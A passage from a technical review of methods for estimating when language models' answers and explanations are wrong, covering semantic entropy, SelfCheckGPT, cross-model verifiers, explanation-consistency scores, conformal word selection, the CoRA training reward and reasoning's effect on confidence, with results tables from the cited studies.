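The experiments used six models, all now old: LLaMA 2 Chat in three sizes, Falcon Instruct in two and Mistral 7B Instruct. The five datasets covered trivia, Wikipedia facts, life sciences, Google searches and school maths, with 400 test questions from each. The models had to answer in a full sentence without any supporting text. For each question, a model generated ten answers for calculating the entropy and one more with very little randomness, which GPT-4 marked right or wrong.

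| Method | Average AUROC over 30 combinations of model and dataset |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping | 0.691 |
| Classifier on hidden states | 0.687 |

P(True), a method from Kadavath and colleagues, prompts the model with its own sampled answers and a question about whether the main one is true. The confidence is the probability of the token for "true". In this test, the prompt also included up to 20 examples labeled as correct or incorrect. The classifier was a logistic regression on the model's final hidden state, a simpler method related to P(IK).

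The discrete version, which can be used with only black-box access, did about as well as the token-weighted one. Semantic entropy needed no labels, while the classifier got worse when tested on a different dataset from the one it was trained on. The P(True) baseline seemed to improve with model size, so the gap between it and semantic entropy might be smaller for today's models.

Some of the errors came from the grouping. Whether two answers mean the same thing depends on what the person asking wants to know. When LLaMA 2 gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others, the two-way test separated them, so the model looked uncertain.

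### Longer answers: biographies and SelfCheckGPT

Two paragraphs may agree on some claims and differ on others, so Farquhar and colleagues scored each claim separately in 21 short biographies written by GPT-4. A model split the biographies into 150 claims, 45 of them false, and for each claim wrote six questions it might answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times. A claim's score is the average discrete semantic entropy over its six questions, counting the original claim as one of the answers to each.

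The researchers needed this indirect route because regenerating a sentence often changes the topic. One attempt may describe a person's family and the next the person's job, and that difference isn't evidence about whether either is correct. The method had a better AUROC than P(True) and than asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true. However, when the researchers discarded more than the worst 20% of claims, the remaining claims were slightly more accurate with P(True).

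Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) had already tried a more direct method in *SelfCheckGPT*. It takes one long answer, samples 20 more answers to the same prompt, and checks each sentence of the original against all of them. In the most accurate variant, ChatGPT classifies each new answer as supporting the sentence or not. If 15 of the 20 support it and five don't, the sentence gets a score of 5/20 = 0.25, where 0 means full support and 1 means none. The method doesn't group answers by meaning or compute entropy. Because each sentence gets its own score, the scores also show which parts of the answer to check.

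The researchers had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. Only 27% were fully accurate. The results below are areas under precision-recall curves, for which random guessing scores the share of sentences of the kind being looked for:

| Method | Finding inaccurate sentences | Finding accurate sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 73.0 | 27.0 |
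| LLaMA 30B's token probabilities for GPT-3's text | 75.4 | 41.3 |
| GPT-3's own token probabilities | 83.2 | 54.0 |
| SelfCheckGPT, looking for words that are rare in the samples | 85.6 | 58.5 |
| SelfCheckGPT, using an entailment model | 92.5 | 66.1 |
| SelfCheckGPT, asking ChatGPT | 93.4 | 67.1 |

SelfCheckGPT beat GPT-3's own token probabilities using text alone. A small entailment model did almost as well as ChatGPT and is much cheaper to run. (The two other variants, based on sentence similarity and on generated quiz questions, did less well.)

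Checking a sentence against other samples is still a weaker test than checking it against outside evidence. Manakul and colleagues also tried to detect badly wrong sentences in passages that were not entirely invented, a task on which random guessing scores 29.7. ChatGPT scored 53.2 when asked to compare the sentences with GPT-3's samples, and 65.3 when asked to compare them with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article.

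### A graph instead of groups

Sorting answers into groups forces a yes-or-no decision about each pair. *Generating with Confidence*, by Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), discusses a question about which city had Zeus as its patron god, where the answers "Olympia" and "Greece" are neither the same nor completely different. A model can also judge entailment inconsistently, matching answer A with B and B with C, but not A with C.

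Their method keeps a similarity between 0 and 1 for every pair of answers. This can be the share of words the two have in common or an entailment model's probability that one follows from the other, averaged over both directions. The answers then form a graph in which the similarities are the strengths of the links. With W for the table of similarities and D for a diagonal matrix holding the total of each row, the method computes

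L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2)

and takes the eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_m of this matrix, known as the graph Laplacian. The uncertainty score is

U = Σₖ max(0, 1 − λₖ)

If every similarity is exactly 0 or 1 and the groups are consistent, U is the number of groups, which is 4 for the scattered answers about Vanuatu and 1 for the unanimous ones. Similarities between 0 and 1 can give fractional counts. For two answers with similarity s, U is 2/(1 + s), so a pair with similarity 0.5 counts as 1.33 meanings.

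The score has a finer scale but loses some information about group sizes. When similarities are all-or-nothing, five answers split 4 to 1 and five split 3 to 2 both count as two meanings, whereas discrete semantic entropy is 0.72 bits for the first split and 0.97 bits for the second.

The method needs only text, because a separate small model judges the entailment. Lin, Trivedi and Sun also criticise researchers who use a score for the question to predict whether one answer is right. In their experiments, scores for individual answers, based on the same similarities, predicted this more reliably.

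### When all the samples are wrong

All these methods assume that a model that doesn't know the answer will give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. Farquhar and colleagues exclude cases where this assumption fails, such as when the model has learned a common misconception from its training data. Farquhar said in a University of Oxford announcement (2024) that their method won't catch consistent mistakes, and that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic.

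How much this matters depends on what share of errors are of this kind. Farquhar and colleagues argue that arbitrary errors must be a main category, because semantic entropy beat a classifier that could in principle detect the other kinds too. That was a reasonable conclusion for the models of the time, but later evidence supports it less.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 samples for each question that a model had answered wrongly. If all of them meant the same as the original wrong answer, they called it a self-consistent error. They then tested how well different methods separated these errors, and the remaining ones, from correct answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions:

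| Method | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| P(True) | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Probe trained on trivia questions | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.79 | 0.92 |

Across four models and two datasets, semantic entropy scored 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors and 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors. The low scores almost follow from the definition of self-consistent errors. When all the samples agree on a wrong answer, its entropy is about as low as it can be, so correct answers can at best match it. The probes' drop on these errors is more informative because it doesn't follow from the definition. It suggests that self-consistent errors resemble correct answers more than other errors do, even in the model's hidden states.

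Tan, Sun and colleagues compared nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the errors in larger models, and a method that detects only disagreement will miss them.

TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, is a good test for such errors. *The Confidence Manifold*, by Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that linear probes on hidden states reach AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 on it, far ahead of semantic entropy and P(True). On ordinary questions the probes only match those two methods. The comparison may favor the probes, because the researchers tested them on right and wrong answers supplied by the dataset, and a score that depends only on the question, like semantic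 entropy, can't separate two answers to it. The probes also generalized poorly, with AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 when they were trained on one dataset and tested on another.

### Reasoning makes errors more alike

Reasoning models differ from ordinary ones in many ways, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of reasoning by comparing them. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (September 2026) avoided this problem by using Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without written reasoning using the same weights. Two sizes of Qwen3 answered each question eight times in each mode, across five sets of maths, science and general exam questions.

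The main measure was the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If a model gives six wrong answers, of which four are identical and the other two match nothing else, the chance is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5) = 0.4. Reasoning raised the average chance in all ten comparisons. For the model with 8 billion parameters, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on a set of maths problems and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

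Reasoning also makes a model right more often, so the two modes get partly different problems wrong. Althoubi repeated the analysis on problems that both modes got wrong at least twice, and the chance still rose in all nine comparisons with enough data.

Choosing the most common of several sampled answers remained about as useful overall with reasoning, because the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were correct fell from 37% to 14%. On the main maths set, it removed about a quarter of the errors left by a single answer, both with and without reasoning. The study counted exact matches and did not compute semantic entropy, but identical wrong answers would lower semantic entropy too. Del and colleagues similarly found that self-consistency weakened with longer reasoning.

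High agreement can also be badly misleading in ordinary models. Ding, cited by Althoubi, found that GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA-Diamond questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. This figure is only approximate, because the data came from students' course projects that did not record the exact version of the model.

### Bringing in a second model

When a model repeats the same mistake, called a self-consistent error, another model may not share it. Tan, Sun and colleagues found that only 9.6% of Qwen2.5 14B's self-consistent errors were also self-consistent errors for Llama 3.1 70B. They therefore gave the target model's answer to a second model, called a verifier, and trained a probe on the verifier's hidden states. The final score is a weighted mix of this probe's output and that of another probe on the target model's hidden states.

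Adding the second probe raised the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors on SciQ from 0.79 to 0.87. In a separate test on Qwen2.5 7B, the best mix with a 72-billion-parameter verifier gave the target model's own states no weight. The method could therefore work on a commercial model that returns only text, as long as the user can run a verifier. Unlike semantic entropy, it needs correctness labels for training.

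Gorbett and Jana (2026) need neither labels nor training in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*. Their verifier reads the question and the answer, and they record the probability it gives to each of the answer's T tokens. From these they compute the cross-model perplexity:

exp(−(1/T) × Σₜ log p_verifier(token t))

A perplexity of 1 means the verifier gave every token a probability of 1, and a perplexity of 2 means a typical token probability of one half. In one example, Llama 3 8B outputs that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. The verifier, Qwen2.5 7B, gives "1942" a low probability, so the perplexity is high and the answer looks suspect.

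On MMLU, the average AUROC over 15 pairs of models was 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the entropy of the answering model's tokens. The verifier didn't have to be much better than the answering model. When Qwen2.5 7B checked OLMo 7B, the AUROC was 0.896, while OLMo's token entropy was no better than chance at 0.503. The advantage was smaller on school maths, and on trivia the answering model's own probabilities sometimes did better. Gorbett and Jana acknowledge that semantic entropy reaches a higher AUROC, but it takes 10 to 100 times as much computation per question.

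They believe they are the first to use another model's token probabilities for a fixed answer in this way, but Manakul and colleagues had tried nearly the same thing on GPT-3's passages. In that test, the LLaMA 30B row in the SelfCheckGPT table, the method was barely better than random guessing at finding inaccurate sentences. Manakul and colleagues suspected that models differ in writing style, so one model can assign a low probability to a correct sentence written by another. This would explain why the method works better on short answers, where style can vary less. It may therefore be a poor choice for biographies or reports.

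A second model can also supply answers of its own. Gorbett and Jana describe a method by Hamidieh and colleagues that compares the meanings of answers from several models of similar size and captures uncertainty that repeated samples from one model miss. The method takes more computation but needs only the text of the answers.

### Better grouping, and where sampling still works

Other work tries to improve the grouping. *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, by Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026), drops the entailment model and clusters the answers by their embeddings. It tries different numbers of clusters and rejects any result that contains a loosely packed cluster. Each cluster is centred on one of the actual answers, so a person can see what the cluster stands for.

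The AUROC stays competitive with that of ordinary semantic entropy, but the method has two settings that the researchers tune for each model and dataset using correctness labels. It also weights the clusters by token probabilities, so in its current form it needs more than the sampled text. Better grouping could prevent mistakes like the split between "1998" and "1 October 1998", but it cannot help when all the samples share one wrong meaning, because they then belong in a single group.

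Sampling remains useful when a model's errors vary. *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, by Mudgal (2026), gives an example in which Qwen2.5 0.5B had to choose the best ending for a passage. It answered D, and its token probabilities showed almost no uncertainty. But five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, which is again an entropy of 1.92 bits. The system therefore passed the question to a model six times as large, which correctly chose B.

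Across seven pairs of small and larger models and five datasets, sending high-entropy questions to the larger model gave the best accuracy in 13 of 35 cases, more than any other approach. The small model alone was best in 11. Each test had only 20 to 50 questions. Much of the gain came from the larger model's ability. For SmolLM2 360M, the average gain was 26 percentage points with a strong larger model and 3 with a weaker one. Gemma 3 1B gave the same wrong answers every time, so the system never sent its questions to the larger model.

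Sampling is less reliable on hard questions, where Hayes and colleagues found that semantic entropy was no better than chance. Testing a model on a small set of labelled questions from the intended use would show whether its wrong answers tend to vary between samples or repeat.

### The cost in queries

Each method needs extra work beyond the original answer:

| Method | Extra answers from the target model | Work for other models |
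|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, short answers | 10 per question | Comparing up to 45 pairs, in both directions |
| Semantic entropy, biographies | 18 per claim | Splitting the text, writing questions and comparing answers |
| SelfCheckGPT | 20 per passage | 20 checks per sentence |
| Cross-model perplexity | None | One reading of the answer by the verifier |

Short answers usually need far fewer than 45 comparisons, because the program checks each new answer against only one member of each existing group. If all ten answers agree, it makes nine comparisons. Kuhn and colleagues point out that their entailment model is so small that comparing a pair takes less time than generating one token with the main model. Most of the computation goes into generating the samples. Checking the 150 claims in the *Nature* study's biographies required 2,700 extra answers, or about 130 per biography.

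Fewer samples may be enough. When Manakul and colleagues cut SelfCheckGPT's samples from 20 to 4, the correlation between its scores for whole passages and human ratings fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. Gal, an author of both semantic entropy papers, told the University of Oxford that the extra computation is well worth it where reliability matters. This is more convincing for one-sentence answers than for long chains of reasoning.

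## Why these methods score answers, and what happens when explanations are scored

In 2023, Tanneru and colleagues wrote that researchers had estimated confidence only for language models' answers, using external calibrators, fine-tuning or methods that don't need logits. They proposed also scoring explanations, meaning the text a model gives as its reasons for an answer, such as a chain of reasoning steps or a list of the important words in the question.

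The remark is slightly too strong, because in the same year Xiong and colleagues tested a multi-step prompt that asked for a confidence in each step, though only to multiply them into a confidence for the answer. Tanneru and colleagues don't discuss why researchers had concentrated on answers, but the methods suggest several reasons.

### Why answers are easier to score

Most calibrators and fine-tuning methods need answers labeled correct or incorrect, and so does any test of a confidence score. Short answers are easy to label. In one example from Tanneru and colleagues, Jake has 17 peaches, 11 fewer than Steven, and the question is how many Steven has. A program only has to check for 28. But an explanation could add 11 to 17 or solve x − 11 = 17, in two steps or in five. No list of reference texts covers every acceptable version, so a person or a strong model has to read each explanation.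 Even then, a single label of correct or incorrect poorly describes a text in which some claims are right and others wrong.

Sampling methods require checking whether two outputs agree. This is simple for numerical answers such as 28 and 27, but harder for chains of reasoning, which can differ in the order, number and size of their steps and still make the same argument.

Using the answer's label for the explanation doesn't work either, because a right answer can come with bad reasons. In an example from *CoRA* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model correctly chooses "swallow" with almost complete confidence, but its reasoning includes the claim that bats lay eggs.

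An explanation can also state the right facts and then draw the wrong conclusion. The prompt in *Understanding the Uncertainty of LLM Explanations* (Da, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample explanation for the question of what season it is in Canada when it is summer in Australia. The explanation correctly states that the two countries are in opposite hemispheres, which have opposite seasons, but concludes that it is summer in Canada. This was presumably a slip by the researchers, but one of the RLCR models often made the same kind of mistake.

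An explanation can also fail in two different ways. It can be incorrect, or it can be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect what produced the answer. These invented cases for the peaches question show the combinations:

| | Correct steps | A wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The model adds 11 to 17 and answers 28 | The model subtracts 11 from 17 and answers 6 |
| Unfaithful | The model remembers 28 from its training data and writes the addition to fit | The model remembers 28 and justifies it with a false sum |

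A careful reader can find the wrong steps, but can't tell from the text which of the two explanations in the left-hand column is faithful, because they can be identical word for word. Researchers can only test faithfulness indirectly, by changing the question or the reasoning and observing what happens to the output.

### Stated confidence in an explanation

Tanneru and colleagues studied two kinds of explanation from InstructGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one, the model gave each word in the question an importance score, with the scores adding up to 100, and in the other it reasoned step by step. They used 100 questions from each of five datasets: three sets of maths problems (GSM8K, SVAMP and ASDiv), StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions, and a set of sentences about sports that the model had to judge as plausible or not.

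They first asked the model how confident it was in its explanation. Its stated confidence averaged 94.46%, and most values were at or near 100%. In the paper's example, the model scores how important each word is to the problem, giving "peaches" 60 and the two names 20 each. The list leaves out the numbers 11 and 17 and the word "fewer", although the problem can't be solved without them. The model states 100% confidence, and its answer, 28, is right.

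Tanneru and colleagues call this overconfidence. That is plausible, but they had no labels for the explanations, so they could not compare 94.46% with the share that were good. They argue more convincingly that confidence scores can't help anyone decide which explanations to trust if nearly every explanation gets the same score.

It is also unclear what the number refers to. The model wrote it on the same line as the final answer, and some versions of the prompt defined it as certainty that the answer was correct. A model that interpreted the request this way would have been rating its answer again.

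### Agreement between explanations

The other approach measured how much several explanations of the same answer agreed. The researchers collected these explanations in two ways. In the first, InstructGPT rewrote each question in ten forms, such as "How many peaches does Steven possess?", and the target model explained its answer to each. In the second, they sampled five explanations using the original question, with some randomness in the choice of tokens.

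For word importance, they compared the three most important words in each new list with those in the original list. Their main measure is the share of words that hold the same position in both. If one list is "17, 11, fewer" and the other is "17, fewer, 11", the agreement is 1/3, even though the words are the same.

For step-by-step reasoning, they looked for matching steps. Let E(a, b) be 1 if steps a and b entail each other, according to an entailment model, and 0 otherwise. The agreement between a chain with m steps and a chain with n steps is

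[Σᵢ maxⱼ E(aᵢ, bⱼ) + Σⱼ maxᵢ E(aᵢ, bⱼ)] / (m + n)

The agreement between two chains is the share of their steps that have a match in the other chain. In the paper's example, the model's chain has three steps: Jake has 11 fewer peaches than Steven, Jake has 17, and Steven therefore has 17 + 11 = 28. If another sample combines the first two facts in one step and then concludes that Steven has 28, only the conclusions match, because the combined step contains more than either separate one. Two of the five steps then have a match, so the agreement is 0.4, although the reasoning is the same.

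An explanation's score is its average agreement with the new explanations. Tanneru and colleagues confusingly define this as its "uncertainty". Elsewhere they call it explanation confidence, which fits better because the score rises as the explanations become more alike. Like other sampling scores, it is also high when a model repeats the same mistake.

### Do correct answers have more consistent explanations?

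Tanneru and colleagues report that they do, and illustrate the claim with step-by-step explanations from GPT-3.5, but the statistical tests in their appendix give it much weaker support. Each test compares the agreement scores of correct and wrong answers and produces a p-value, which is the chance of a difference at least this large if there were no real difference. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

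| p-value | GPT-3.5, paraphrases | GPT-3.5, samples | InstructGPT, paraphrases | InstructGPT, samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.922 | 0.461 | 0.120 | 0.002 |
| SVAMP | 0.076 | 0.221 | 0.010 | 0.446 |
| ASDiv | 0.196 | 0.077 | 0.0003 | below 0.0001 |
| StrategyQA | 0.784 | 0.331 | 0.870 | 0.919 |
| Sports | 0.167 | 0.281 | 0.398 | 0.487 |

None of the ten comparisons for GPT-3.5 has a p-value below 0.05, and in three of them explanations were more consistent for wrong answers than for right ones. For InstructGPT, four of the ten p-values are below 0.05, all on maths problems. If there were no real differences, about one of the 20 tests would fall below 0.05 by chance, so the effect on InstructGPT's maths explanations is probably real. The tests found no sign of it on the other two kinds of question for either model, but with only 100 questions per dataset, they could easily have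 missed a modest difference.

Even a clear difference would have shown only that consistent reasoning tends to accompany a right answer, as self-consistency already does, and not that the reasoning itself was right.

### Are consistent explanations more faithful?

The paper's other main claim is that explanations with higher agreement are more faithful. To test this for word importance, the researchers replaced the important words in a question with synonyms and checked whether the new explanation listed the synonyms in the same positions. They measured agreement in a very similar way, by comparing the word lists from a question and a reworded version of it. A model whose lists are stable will do well on both measures, whether or not the listed words affected its answer.

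For step-by-step reasoning, they used Lanham and colleagues' early answering test. The model has to answer after seeing only the first step of its reasoning, then the first two, and so on. If it gives its final answer from the start, the later steps probably didn't produce it. If the answer changes until the reasoning is nearly complete, the steps seem to matter.

This test gives one faithfulness value per dataset, so the claim rests on five data points, all from InstructGPT, and the researchers say the pattern holds for four of them. The type of question could explain the pattern even if agreement and faithfulness are unrelated. On yes-or-no questions, a model that guesses from half an explanation will often match its final answer by luck, which makes the reasoning look unfaithful. This seldom happens when the answer is a number.

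### Comparing the shape of the reasoning

Da and colleagues object that a chain of steps is too simple, because one conclusion may depend on several earlier ones. They have the model list sub-questions, answer each one, and connect them in a graph that leads from the question to the result. In the Canada example, each country's location is a separate branch, and the two branches meet at the fact that the countries lie in opposite hemispheres.

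The model does this ten times for each question. A program then measures the distance between two graphs as the smallest total of edits that turns one into the other. Replacing one statement with another adds 1 minus the similarity of their embeddings, so replacing a statement with one that means nearly the same adds almost nothing. Deleting a statement adds more if it is unlike the rest of its graph. The uncertainty score is the variance of the distances between graphs.

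*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* gives the formula as the variance of the distances over all pairs of different graphs. Variance is an odd choice here because it would be zero if every graph were equally far from every other, just as it would be for ten identical graphs. The average distance would differ between the two cases.

Da and colleagues tested their score against faithfulness, again with early answering, but measured for each explanation:

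faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) Σₖ [the answer after k steps is the final answer]

The sum includes the complete explanation, which matches by definition. A two-step explanation therefore can't score above 0.5, while a ten-step one can reach 0.9. This gives longer explanations an advantage unrelated to faithfulness.

A good uncertainty score should fall as faithfulness rises, so the correlation between them should be negative. The researchers calculated it over random batches of 20 questions from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and from GSM8K. They also retested Tanneru and colleagues' step agreement:

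| Correlation with faithfulness | BoolQ, step agreement | BoolQ, graphs | GSM8K, step agreement | GSM8K, graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.03 | −0.03 | −0.12 | −0.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | −0.22 | −0.29 | −0.40 | −0.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | −0.14 | −0.13 | −0.43 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.07 | −0.24 | −0.04 | −0.14 |
| Phi-4 | 0.08 | 0.01 | −0.14 | 0.12 |

Da and colleagues' method had the most negative correlation with faithfulness of the five methods they tested in six of ten cases, though they write that it consistently outperforms the others. Even the strongest correlation, −0.43, accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in faithfulness. They note that the method suits models that follow instructions well, because weaker ones often fail to produce a usable graph.

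The results for step agreement are hard to interpret because Da and colleagues define it as agreement, which should rise with faithfulness if Tanneru and colleagues are right, but list it as an uncertainty score, which should fall. The GSM8K column supports the original claim, though mostly weakly, if they reversed the score before calculating the correlations, and contradicts it if they didn't.

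The graphs can also be used to measure how much of an explanation is redundant, as the share of statements that don't lie on any path from the question to the result. This share was high for GPT-4o-mini and fairly low for the distilled DeepSeek-R1.

### A guarantee about important words

Li and Huai (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models for Question Answering*, get round the lack of labels by narrowing the task. An explanation in their method is just a set of words from the question, and human annotators have marked the words they consider essential. The method builds on conformal prediction, a family of techniques that use labelled examples to set a threshold with a guaranteed average error on new cases. It works like this:

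1. The model gives every word in a question an importance score from 0 to 1.
2. The explanation consists of all words that score at least 1 − λ. A larger λ lets in more words.
3. On n labelled questions, the researchers measure the average share of essential words that the explanation misses. They choose the smallest λ for which this share is at most α − (1 − α)/n, where α is the error they are willing to accept.

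For a new question, the expected share of missed words is then at most α. The correction (1 − α)/n allows for the possibility that the new question is harder than the labelled ones. With α = 0.2 and 1,000 labelled questions, the correction lowers the limit from 0.2 to 0.1992.

The guarantee holds even if the model's importance scores are useless, because the threshold then lets in more words. In the extreme case, the explanation is the whole question, which contains every important word but explains nothing. The size of the set is therefore as important as the guarantee.

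Li and Huai tested the method on medical questions with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, at α = 0.45 and α = 0.8. The error stayed within the limit. At α = 0.45, it was 0.44 for Gemini on one dataset, and the explanations on another averaged about three words. These limits are lenient, since an α of 0.45 guarantees only 55% of the essential words and an α of 0.8 only 20%. For one question about a knee injury, the method selected six words, including "lateral", "knee", "tackled" and "twisting", which the annotators had also marked.

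The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so any single explanation may miss every essential word. It also doesn't cover whether the answer is right or whether the model used the essential words to reach it, since the annotators marked the words that matter to a person who has read a reference explanation.

Like other conformal methods, this one assumes that new questions resemble the labelled ones. Typing errors or unusual wording can break that assumption, and in a test with altered questions the error often exceeded the limit. Li and Huai's more robust version considers every question that could have been the original, assuming no more than a set number of words were replaced, and uses each word's highest importance score among them. This kept the error within the limit but made the sets slightly larger.

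### Explanations as evidence about the answer

Most researchers who use explanations still want to estimate confidence in the answer. They then have correctness labels again, and only need to test whether the reasoning helps predict them. *A Systematic Evaluation* describes several methods that do this using only the target model's text.

T3, short for "think twice before trusting", has the model argue for every option in a multiple-choice question before it gives the probabilities. This extends top-K, because the model has to give reasons for the alternatives as well as name them. Introspective uncertainty quantification has the model reread its reasoning and state its confidence again. The strictest of the method's three prompts tells the model to look for flaws in the reasoning and leaves out the earlier confidence, so that the model can't just repeat it.

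PathConv joins several sampled chains of reasoning into one graph by linking steps that mean the same thing. The confidence in an answer is the fraction of routes through the graph that end at that answer. If six routes lead to 1912 and two lead to 1913, the confidence in 1912 is 0.75. Two chains that reach the same answer through one shared step can produce four routes, because the first half of each chain connects to the second half of both. Samples that agree in their reasoning therefore count for more than they would in self-consistency. A variant, PathWeight, gives more weight to routes through steps that many samples share.

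In the paper's tests on open-ended questions, PathWeight and step agreement (Tanneru and colleagues) were both relatively weak at scoring answers. *A Systematic Evaluation* suggests that step agreement is too strict, since chains with the same conclusion often differ in their steps, as in the peaches example. PathWeight is less strict but still depends on matching steps correctly. Adding the target model's reasoning to APRICOT's input also didn't improve its AUROC.

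### CoRA: rewarding confidence that the reasoning supports

Xiong, Liu and colleagues use explanations in training. Their aim is that a model should be confident only when its reasoning supports its answer. For each response to a multiple-choice question, they calculate three numbers:

- y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
- C is the probability that the model gives to the option it chose, after writing its reasoning.
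- Q, also from 0 to 1, is another model's rating of how well the reasoning supports that option. This judge doesn't know the correct answer. It uses a list of criteria, such as whether the reasoning cites relevant evidence and whether it leads to the chosen option.

The reward is

y(1 + λT) − γ(1 − y)C − β max(C − Q, 0)

where T is high if C and Q are both high and close together, and λ, γ and β are fixed weights. A confident wrong answer lowers the reward, and so does any confidence above the judge's rating.

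Unlike the RLCR reward, this one isn't a proper scoring rule, and it gives the model no incentive to report the true probability that the answer is right. For a given explanation, the expected reward is piecewise linear in C, with a bend at C = Q, so it is highest at C = 0, C = Q or C = 1.

The researchers trained three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using just 200 questions from each of three datasets, and tested them on 500 others. The average gap between C and Q was smaller with CoRA than with a reward for correctness alone in all nine comparisons. Calibration was mixed, with a lower ECE than the correctness reward in five of the nine. The medical exam questions in MedQA show how these two results can differ. These are the figures for Gemma 2 9B:

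| | Accuracy | ECE | Judge's average rating | Gap between confidence and rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.8% | 0.469 | 0.815 | 0.183 |
| Correctness reward | 54.6% | 0.433 | 0.826 | 0.169 |
| CoRA | 55.6% | 0.422 | 0.945 | 0.060 |

CoRA cut the gap by two thirds, almost entirely by raising the judge's ratings of the model's reasoning. Assuming nearly all of the calibration error was overconfidence, average confidence fell only from about 0.99 to 0.98. After training, the model still got 44% of the questions wrong, yet the judge rated its reasoning at 0.945 on average. For this model, training improved the ratings of the reasoning much more than the accuracy of the answers. That could do harm, because explanations can make people rely more on an answer even when it is wrong, as Xiong, Liu and colleagues point out.

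CoRA did better on maths, where ECE was 0.013 to 0.043 lower than with the correctness reward for all three models. The wording of the reasoning also became a better guide to whether an answer was right. A simple classifier that used only surface features of the text had an AUROC of 0.741 for Qwen2.5 7B after CoRA and 0.592 after training with the correctness reward. On the medical and science questions, CoRA's AUROCs were between 0.503 and 0.627.

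The judge can't detect unfaithful reasoning either. Xiong, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation may support the answer well without reflecting how the model chose it.

### Why reasoning makes wrong answers look certain

CoRA takes its confidence from the answer's token probability after the model has written its reasoning. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) found that for models that answer questions about images, this probability becomes a worse guide to correctness when the model reasons first. In one example, a model measures a 2-inch object as 3 inches long. It makes this mistake with or without reasoning, but its probability for "3" rises as the reasoning approaches that conclusion.

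The reasoning usually reaches an answer before the model writes its final answer, so the final answer's tokens are easy to predict. Their probability then mostly reflects whether the answer fits the preceding text, and it can be high even when both the reasoning and the answer are wrong.

The table shows how well three kinds of score ranked Qwen3-VL-8B's answers, with and without a prompt to reason step by step. The measure is the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

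| | Token probability of the answer | Probability of "yes" when asked if the answer is right | Self-consistency, ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 0.710 → 0.231 | 0.709 → 0.314 | 0.525 → 0.264 |
| General knowledge | 0.525 → 0.241 | 0.465 → 0.441 | 0.436 → 0.478 |
| Expert-level exams | 0.450 → 0.123 | 0.380 → 0.409 | 0.107 → 0.434 |
| Maths | 0.432 → 0.219 | 0.473 → 0.557 | 0.345 → 0.684 |

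Reasoning made token probabilities much less reliable as a sign of whether an answer was right on all four sets, even though accuracy rose on the exams and on maths. Self-consistency improved on every set except pet breeds, where reasoning doesn't help. With a version of the model trained to reason, the ratio on maths was 0.011 for token probability, which means the ranking was almost random, and 0.767 for self-consistency. On all four sets, asking that version whether its answer was right gave a worse ranking than asking the ordinary model.

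These results for self-consistency seem to conflict with those of Del and colleagues, who found that it got weaker with longer reasoning. But Del and colleagues compared short and long reasoning in a text-only model, while Welch and colleagues compared reasoning with answering directly. Agreement between sampled answers may become more informative with some reasoning and less informative with a lot of it.

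Welch and colleagues also found that repeated mentions of the answer in the reasoning raised its token probability, even when they looked only at wrong answers. The length of the reasoning didn't explain this, since longer reasoning went with lower confidence.

To test this directly, they took about 3,900 general-knowledge questions where the reasoning mentioned the final answer. They replaced every mention with a placeholder and recalculated the probability of the same answer. The rejection ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 the model had without reasoning. Hiding the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. On maths, hiding random tokens made the ranking much worse, probably because it removed parts of the calculation.

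## Tests that compare the methods side by side

Scores from separate experiments aren't enough to determine which method is best, because the questions, target models and marking rules all differ. Researchers also tend to set up their own method better than the methods they compare it with. For example, Mbacke and colleagues got near-chance results from APRICOT with its default settings. A few studies reduce these problems by running existing methods on the same questions.

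### Twenty-four methods that need only text

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* compares 24 methods on four models: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. The researchers used 500 questions from each of four datasets. Answers were free-text for TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CoQA, which GPT-5.1 marked, and multiple-choice for TruthfulQA. Some methods suit only one format, so the free-text and multiple-choice results cover different sets of methods. Methods that repeat the same prompt drew five samples.

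Three of the best methods build on stated confidence:

- The probability-distribution prompt extends top-K. The model lists several candidate answers plus "None of the above", and the probabilities have to add up to 1.
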